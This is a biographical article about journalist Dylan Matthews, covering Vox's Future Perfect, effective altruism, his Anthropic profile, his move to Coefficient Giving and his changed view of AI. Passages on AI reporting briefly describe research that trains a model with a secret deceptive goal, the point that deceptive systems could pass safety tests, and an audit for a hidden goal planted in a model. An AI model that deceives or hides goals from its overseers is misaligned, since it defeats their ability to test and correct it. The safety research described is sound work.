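"I'm an EA, but my editor is not," Matthews wrote in the same essay, adding that most of the section's staff weren't either. He had signed the Giving What We Can pledge to donate 10 percent of his income for life, and over the years he had given tens of thousands of dollars to charities GiveWell recommends. Vox let Future Perfect's writers cover organizations they had donated to, as long as they disclosed the donations when relevant. It also kept editorial decisions separate from fundraising.

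Piper had distinguished Future Perfect from effective altruism a little differently in 2019. She, Matthews and Klein were all effective altruists, she said, but the section was "not an EA project," and if GiveWell turned out to be fraudulently buying yachts, it would report that in detail. Neither Vox nor effective altruists had wanted the movement's name on the section, Vox because it wanted its independence and effective altruists because they didn't want the public to take Vox's mistakes for theirs. At the launch, in *Vox has a new department, Future Perfect, covering the world*, Piper had also worried that EA's ideas might get watered down as they reached more people.

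When Matthews considered writing a book about effective altruism, he listed in an EA Forum comment the reasons readers outside the movement might distrust him: he identified as an effective altruist, gave to GiveWell, had signed the pledge, and had many friends in the movement.

He was also open about trying to persuade people. Some effective altruists objected that he had written one of his articles for center-left readers. He apologized if it had put others off, but explained that Vox's data showed its readers leaned left. He wanted to convince people of EA's core ideas, so he used arguments that would make sense to them. In his 2023 interview with Clearer Thinking, he said that articles that only reinforce what readers already believe have almost no impact. By that standard, his attacks on Republican budgets probably did less good than his article on wild animals.

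His record of covering the movement itself is fairly good. *Some post-EAG thoughts on journalists*, an EA Forum post about reporters at EA conferences, described him as "straightforwardly an EA" who had still reported critically on one, referring to his 2015 article about the weekend at Google. Bankman-Fried's grant didn't protect him from critical coverage either. In November 2022 Piper published an exchange of messages in which he was dismissive about ethics. *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity* recounts that critics immediately took it as proof that the whole movement was a sham. FTX had already failed by then, so Matthews's coverage from August is a harder test, and the results are mixed. He saw that the advertising was wrong and that the money was dangerous for the movement, but not that the company was a fraud, which few people outside FTX recognized.

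### Reporting on AI

Piper and Sigal Samuel did much of the section's early reporting on AI. Matthews wrote about it too. On the EA Forum, he thanked a reader for correcting one of his posts and admitted that he hadn't seen *The Terminator* in a while when he wrote the post.

His longest article on the subject was *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, a profile of Anthropic that Vox published on July 17, 2023. Seven former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic in 2021 to build AI with more attention to safety. When Matthews visited its San Francisco offices in May 2023, he recognized several employees from EA conferences, including Chris Olah and Amanda Askell, whom he had talked to at Google in 2015.

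He opened with Evan Hubinger, a researcher who wanted to build an AI that lies. Hubinger planned to give a version of Claude, the company's AI model, a public goal of being helpful and a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He would then train it with a standard method that rewards answers people rate highly, and see whether the deception survived. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, warned him not to assume that it would. Hubinger answered that if training removed the deception, they might just not have tried hard enough to make the model deceptive.

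Anthropic justified its existence by arguing that researchers need to run experiments like this on the most advanced models, which hardly anyone except a rich company can build. Matthews asked whether such a company makes AI safer or just speeds it up. Anthropic's leaders said they weren't driving a race because they were behind OpenAI in releasing products. An engineer told him that Anthropic had built something as capable as ChatGPT by May 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and had held it back as unsafe. Matthews wasn't convinced, because Pepsi is also behind Coca-Cola, yet Coca-Cola would charge more and innovate less if Pepsi didn't exist.

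David Krueger, a computer scientist at Cambridge, had a more basic objection, which was that tests may never provide solid evidence of safety because a deceptive system could pass them. He thought the leading companies should agree to stop.

Anthropic also gave Matthews an early look at its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust would hold a special class of stock that pays no dividends and can't be sold, and it would eventually choose three of the company's five directors. In theory, people with no financial stake could then stop the company from doing something dangerous. OpenAI's charter, written mainly by Dario Amodei before he left to run Anthropic, included a promise to stop competing with any safety-minded project that came close to human-level AI first, but Anthropic had not matched it. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, told Matthews that companies' incentives were "horrendously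 warped, including ours," and that governments should make the important commitments.

Matthews ended up sympathetic to the founders but uneasy about the arrangement. A government lab would not have to release a product to please investors, but it would struggle to match Anthropic's pay. Anthropic was offering software engineers with a bachelor's degree and a few years' experience $300,000 to $450,000 a year, while a national laboratory offered machine learning scientists with doctorates $120,000 to $144,000. He understood why the founders had gone private, but thought policymakers should still ask whether the public should pay for this work. The article disclosed that McClave, one of the section's funders, had invested in Anthropic, as had Bankman-Fried. *Anthropic Observations*, a detailed commentary on the profile, recommended reading it in full.

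Matthews was more direct about the trust in the interview with Clearer Thinking, recorded before an audience of effective altruists and released that October. He respected all its first trustees, "but they're all EAs," and he thought people with different premises should have a say too. He was glad Anthropic was at least experimenting.

Much of the conversation was about whether AI would take his job. He thought war correspondents and investigative reporters were safer than he was, since their work depends on winning people's trust. Much of his own job was pulling together published information, and chatbots were getting good at that. They still had obvious faults. ChatGPT had invented a philosophy paper that sounded like something its supposed author would have written. But when he asked it to rewrite his work in the style of the New Yorker writer Patrick Radden Keefe, the result was usually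 better than the original. He didn't submit any of these rewrites to his editors, and he found that fixing an AI's draft took longer than writing his own.

He distrusted forecasts about jobs, including his own. A famous 2013 Oxford study had estimated which occupations computers could take over, and he said machines had replaced only a trivial share of those occupations in the ten years since.

Matthews was interested in the windfall clause, a proposal for sharing the wealth if AI made a few companies extraordinarily rich. A company would promise in advance to give away a rising share of any profits above a very high threshold, such as 0.1 percent of the world's economic output. His first instinct was that governments should tax the money instead. But he had seen how hard it was to raise taxes on capital in 2021, even with Democrats in power, and the United States spends very little of its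 revenue on people abroad. He thought giving cash to the poorest people in Africa would be better than 99 percent of what rich governments do with their money.

He was less sure what to make of the risk that AI might wipe people out. The theoretical papers were careful, but nobody could check their models against reality. He preferred to look for imperfect historical parallels, such as how governments came to regulate drugs and nuclear power. He also mentioned a book on why genocide isn't more common, which concludes that mass killing has serious downsides for the killers and that bargaining is usually easier. His interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, replied that this may not hold when one side is vastly more powerful. Matthews agreed that history has no parallel for a superintelligent AI.

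In 2024, Matthews wrote that after many articles on whether AI could kill everyone, "I still don't really know where I come down."

By 2025 he was writing about AI's effects as a current policy issue. In "The right refuses to take AI seriously," he criticized Republicans for cutting the safety net when mass automation might soon destroy jobs. He also wrote an article that year explaining why people were still much better than AI at forecasting.

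## Grantmaking and a changed view of AI, since late 2025

Matthews left Vox in late 2025 to join Open Philanthropy, a funder he had once profiled. Roush (2025) reported the move on October 28 in *Vox senior correspondent Matthews is departing* and wrote that Matthews had started at the site as special projects editor. In the first post of his newsletter, Matthews wrote that giving up professional writing was scary but felt right. Later, while recalling how badly effective altruists took his 2015 article about their conference, he said he left journalism partly because he is "deeply conflict-averse."

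By the time Matthews started in December, his new employer had changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Klemin (2025), in *Monthly Newsletter*, explained that the new name better suited a funder and adviser that works with many donors. Klemin also welcomed Matthews and two others to the Abundance and Growth team, which had more than doubled in size. Coefficient Giving still listed him as an associate program officer in June 2026.

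Bryan Walsh, Vox's senior editorial director and a colleague of Matthews at Future Perfect, made the same move the next summer. He became a senior editor and writer at Coefficient Giving, according to Roush (2026), in *Walsh departs Vox for Coefficient Giving*. Unlike Matthews, who now works on grants, he still writes and edits.

### The Abundance and Growth Fund

In 2013 GiveWell asked Matthews how a donor might spend money on policy advocacy. Answering that question is now a large part of his job. The Abundance and Growth Fund, launched in March 2025, plans to spend at least $120 million over three years to speed up economic growth and scientific progress and to lower the cost of living. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, provided half of the money, and other private donors provided the other half.

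Coefficient Giving argues that complicated rules and slow institutions drive up costs and hold back innovation, often without anyone intending it. The fund pays for advocacy, research and movement-building to change this. It also supports the wider "abundance" and "progress studies" movements, which bring together people from different parties who want to remove such barriers. When the team started a blog, Coefficient Giving set out who leads what under the fund's director, the economist Matt Clancy:

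| Area | Aim | Who works on it |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | Let cities build more homes | Alex Armlovich |
| Innovation policy | Improve the institutions and incentives behind science | Jordan Dworkin |
| Energy | Make it easier to get permits for new energy supply | Willow Latham-Proença |
| Clinical trials | Make trials more efficient, reliable and transparent | Saloni Dattani, as an adviser |
| State capacity, interdisciplinary work and new areas | Help government achieve its goals, and look for further opportunities | Dylan Matthews |

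State capacity is a government's general ability to achieve its policy goals. A legislature can vote for a new benefit and still fail the people it wants to help if no agency can process their applications. The Abundance and Growth Fund's *28 Thoughts on Abundance and Growth* treats the ways people organize themselves, such as the procedure for approving a drug, as a kind of technology. Like other technologies, they turn time and labor into results, and people can improve them. Most of the fund's other work focuses on fixing a particular process, but work on state capacity could help with almost any policy, including those the left and right disagree about.

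The case for growth rests on compounding. Income that grows by 1 percent a year rises by about 65 percent over fifty years, while income that grows by 2 percent a year rises by about 170 percent. Matthews had spent much of his career on how to get more of a country's existing wealth to its poorest people. The two goals are fairly compatible. The Abundance and Growth Fund says growth should be shared broadly, partly because an extra $1,000 means more to someone earning $30,000 than to someone earning $300,000.

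### The newsletter and the book that fell through

Matthews still writes about the poor in his free newsletter, which doesn't represent his employer's views. He called it "a scratchpad, not a job." Because his new colleagues like to put probabilities on their guesses, he gave a 60 percent chance that the newsletter would be overwhelmingly about the history of the welfare state, a 10 percent chance that he would forget about it, and a 30 percent chance that it would turn into something else. By June 2026, Coefficient Giving was describing the newsletter's subjects as ranging from large language models to safety net programs, so it had at least partly turned into something else.

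His interest in the welfare state came from a book he had worked on for much of two years. It fell through in 2025, for reasons he considered mostly too boring to explain. The book was about why the American safety net has grown dramatically and absolute poverty has fallen a great deal over the past half-century, despite Ronald Reagan's presidency, the Republican takeover of Congress in 1994, deregulation and repeated tax cuts.

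Matthews thought the explanation had less to do with public opinion or broad changes in the economy than with a few advocates who came of age in the civil rights and antiwar movements of the 1960s. When the time of mass movements seemed to be ending, they turned to lobbying and working with Congress. He planned to tell the story through three of them:

- Marian Wright Edelman, whose Children's Defense Fund was central to expanding Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, in the 1980s and 1990s.
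- Ron Pollack, who played a central part in expanding food stamps and in the strategy behind the Affordable Care Act, the health care law of 2010.
- Bob Greenstein, who also worked on food stamps. Matthews considers his Center on Budget and Policy Priorities the main reason for the growth of the Earned Income Tax Credit, which adds to the incomes of low-paid workers.

This resembles the advice Matthews gave GiveWell in 2013, when he said that relationships with Congress might matter most on issues where small steps are possible. Checking that the programs grew is much easier than showing that these three people caused the growth. Matthews acknowledges that some of it came from health care getting more expensive, which would have raised Medicaid's costs whatever Edelman did. To credit the advocates with the rest, he would need to show what Congress would have done without them.

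He expected publishers to be wary of a group biography of three people who aren't very famous, but he didn't expect them to doubt that the safety net had grown. Almost everyone he talked to, including agents, editors and funders, was surprised by the idea, and some insisted that the poorest Americans must be worse off than they were fifty years ago.

Part of the disagreement may come from two ways of measuring poverty. Absolute poverty is the share of people living on less than a fixed amount. Relative poverty is the share living on less than some fraction of the typical income, such as half the median. If everyone's income doubled after inflation, absolute poverty would fall and relative poverty would stay the same. Matthews accepts that relative poverty in the United States hasn't fallen much, partly because of rising inequality, and that people's standing in their community matters. But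 he thinks the evidence shows that Americans at the 10th percentile of income lived vastly better lives in 2025 than in 1975.

He also suspected another cause. Most of the people he pitched were liberals or leftists, and he thinks much advocacy on the left assumes you have to describe the world as negatively as possible to make people want to change it. He finds evidence of progress more motivating. Edelman, Pollack and Greenstein spent their lives trying to expand programs for the poor, and the programs expanded.

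The history also matters to Matthews because of AI. He imagines that AI could force workers to change jobs on about the scale of the "China shock," when competition from Chinese imports wiped out many American factory jobs, or, in a more extreme case, that human labor could lose most of its economic value. Either way, he argues, the country would need new forms of social insurance to maintain living standards. He says "we're doomed" if people believe that America can't create such programs, or could only do so around the Great Depression and the Second World War.

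His history is good evidence that something can be done even in a conservative era. But the growth he describes took about fifty years, and AI might displace workers much faster than that.

### "The AI people have been right a lot"

An essay by Matthews appeared on the EA Forum on April 15, 2026, and also in his newsletter. In it, he revisited his 2015 article about EA Global, which had warned that effective altruism was drifting from global poverty toward speculation about AI. He now wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong."

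Matthews thinks his mistake was to dismiss a technology because it didn't exist yet. At the conference, he had met several people who took it seriously and went on to do very influential work. Chris Olah more or less founded mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, and co-founded Anthropic. Amanda Askell is responsible for the personality of Anthropic's model Claude. Buck Shlegeris founded Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on technical AI safety. All three bet much of their careers on AI becoming hugely important. Matthews had thought this was a pretty bad bet, but it turned out better than he could have imagined.

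Matthews thinks he should have been open, as these people were, to the idea that AI might improve quickly and transform society, and that helping people adapt could be one of the most important things to do with a career. He doesn't think he should have adopted their exact views about how dangerous AI was or how it ranked against other causes. They disagreed with each other about that in 2015, when Askell and Shlegeris hadn't yet moved into AI safety full-time, and they still do.

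That leaves a good part of the 2015 article intact. Matthews had objected to the claim that even a minuscule chance of preventing extinction outweighs everything done for the world's poor. He doesn't retract this objection in the essay, and he has little reason to, since even Scott Alexander, his best-known critic, agreed that such reasoning is unreliable. He also gives no estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is. He was still undecided about that in 2024, and having been wrong about the pace of progress doesn't settle it.

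Matthews blames two habits of thought for his error. The first was trusting mainstream institutions to notice anything important. He had reasoned that if AI mattered that much, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings, as climate scientists do, and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock. None of that was happening. He has since concluded that these institutions are worse at predicting the future than he thought, or less interested in trying. Even most computer scientists didn't foresee how far deep learning would go, and Covid showed how unprepared businesses were for rapid change.

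Mainstream computer scientists weren't as dismissive in 2015 as this suggests. Stuart Russell was on the conference's main panel, and the surveys Ryan Carey cited in his reply showed that many AI researchers thought human-level AI could arrive within a few decades. So part of the problem was that Matthews gave little weight to the experts who had spoken up.

The second habit was a bias against anything that sounded like futurism. Matthews saw himself as "a grumpy empiricist." He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but a machine that could outsmart people seemed to him to require too many leaps of imagination. In the summer of 2015, OpenAI didn't exist and nobody had invented the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, so the case for powerful AI had to rely on abstract reasoning and extrapolating trends. Matthews says this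 approach worked "shockingly well" for AI, though he still thinks it is a risky way to make predictions and cites the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, as an example of it going badly wrong.

His main recommendation is to put much more trust than he once did in people who predicted transformative AI early. He calls this a blunt rule and supports it with recent forecasts. Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, two forecasters from the effective altruism and AI risk communities, made predictions at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025 that he describes as very accurate. Their main error was greatly underestimating how much AI companies would earn. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the world would invest $520 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, a forecast many people found extreme. When Matthews wrote, investment was on track to reach $650 billion to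 $700 billion, at least 25 percent more than Aschenbrenner had predicted.

These are good reasons to listen to such people about how fast AI will improve and how much money it will attract, but weaker reasons to trust their predictions about danger, which nobody has been able to check in the same way. Matthews also picks out examples instead of counting the community's hits and misses, and its members disagree so much that some of them must have been wrong. In 2015 he would have needed a way to tell these people apart from the Extropians, and he doesn't offer one.

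Matthews is still extremely skeptical of predictions that the economy will grow by 30 percent a year, but in 2015 he would have dismissed them outright. He cites the writer Keith Gessen on the historian Edward Keenan, who thought the great break in Russian history was the collectivization of farms in the late 1920s and treated the Bolshevik Revolution as a blip. Gessen wrote that people could tell Keenan he was crazy, but nobody would be foolish enough to call him a fool. Matthews tries to treat predictions that AI will soon displace many workers or improve itself without human help the same way. He doesn't expect AI to be running robot factories in the desert anytime soon, but he will listen to anyone who makes the case.

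### Whether being right did any good

Several readers on the EA Forum accepted that the AI people had been right about AI's progress but doubted they had made AI any safer. One skeptic argued that films such as *The Terminator* had made the idea of dangerous AI familiar long before effective altruists took it up. AI companies also have their own reasons to study how their models work, since customers don't want a product nobody understands. If the movement had stuck to malaria nets and farm animals, it might have done more good and kept supporters who were put off by AI.

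Another reader replied that bed nets look like a much worse investment if AI is going to kill everyone within a few years. A net lasts only about three years, but most of its estimated benefit comes from young children who survive, grow up and earn more for decades. This is a sound point about how to value nets, but it favors spending on AI safety only if that spending lowers the risk, which the skeptic doubted.

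As evidence that safety research works, a defender then cited an experiment in which four teams tried to discover a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. The three teams that could examine the model and its training data found the goal. The fourth could only send the model questions, and failed. Two of the successful teams used an interpretability tool, but the third wasn't allowed to and searched the training data instead. The experiment is therefore better evidence for giving auditors full access than for interpretability in particular. It also can't show whether companies would have developed these tools anyway.

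Others credited the movement with helping to build government AI safety institutes, independent groups that test models, and programs that train people for the field. Many of those people took lower-paid jobs to do this work, and even if some of it would have happened eventually, it was better to have it sooner. A critic objected that these are all means to an end, and that nobody had shown they made a catastrophe less likely. The answer was that AI hadn't yet been powerful enough to cause a disaster, so there had been none to prevent. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether this work reduces the risk.

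Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which came to about $37.8 billion at the company's valuation that spring, and many of its early employees have ties to effective altruism. One reader argued that if a substantial share of this money goes to global health or animal welfare, the movement's early interest in AI could end up paying for the causes that Matthews, in 2015, feared it would neglect.

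The blogger henryaj, who joined the movement around 2013, replied more harshly in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*. In the post, which wrongly places Matthews at Vox, henryaj agrees that he misjudged AI but argues that the people who judged it correctly may have brought the danger closer. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, both early effective altruists, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. They meant it as a safety technique, but it also turned raw language models into useful assistants. A small group of effective altruists also worked out early how predictably models improve with size, which made it much less risky for companies to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one.

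henryaj compares them with Leo Szilard, the physicist who realized that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb. Szilard kept his findings quiet for years and urged his colleagues to do the same. He pushed the United States to build the bomb only once it looked as if Germany was trying to. With large language models, it isn't obvious that anyone else was racing when OpenAI began to scale them up. The journalist Karen Hao has reported that Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer for a single model, although many of his OpenAI colleagues doubted it would work.

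Hao's account suggests that OpenAI would have moved more slowly without Amodei. It doesn't show how soon another company would have tried the same thing, and henryaj admits that all this might have happened anyway. Still, Matthews had raised a version of this worry himself in 2015 and in his 2023 profile of Anthropic, and it may be the part of his 2015 article that has held up best. He doesn't return to it in the 2026 essay, where he praises the AI people for how much impact they had without asking whether all of it was good.

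### Working for a funder of AI safety

Matthews also has a professional connection to the subject now, because his employer, Coefficient Giving, is a major funder of AI safety. In 2026 it began Project Tailwind, which looks for founders to start organizations that work on neglected safety problems. In the essay, Matthews mentions in passing that Open Philanthropy is his employer's former name, but not that his employer funds this kind of work.

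His own grants come from a different program, though the two now have the same head. In July 2026, three months after the essay came out, Caleb Watney took charge of both the Abundance and Growth Fund and the organization's work on US AI policy, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). Watney had co-founded a think tank on science and technology policy. Matthews had started to take AI more seriously well before he changed jobs, as his Vox articles from 2023 and 2025 show.

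His new employer's grants are also a partial test of his old fear that AI would crowd out the world's poor. Coefficient Giving says it is urgently scaling up its work on AI and biosecurity, but it has also committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations. In 2026 it announced its largest grant to date, $276 million for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, funded jointly with GiveWell. The money went to the Against Malaria Foundation, the charity Matthews had used in 2013 to show how many lives a banker could save.
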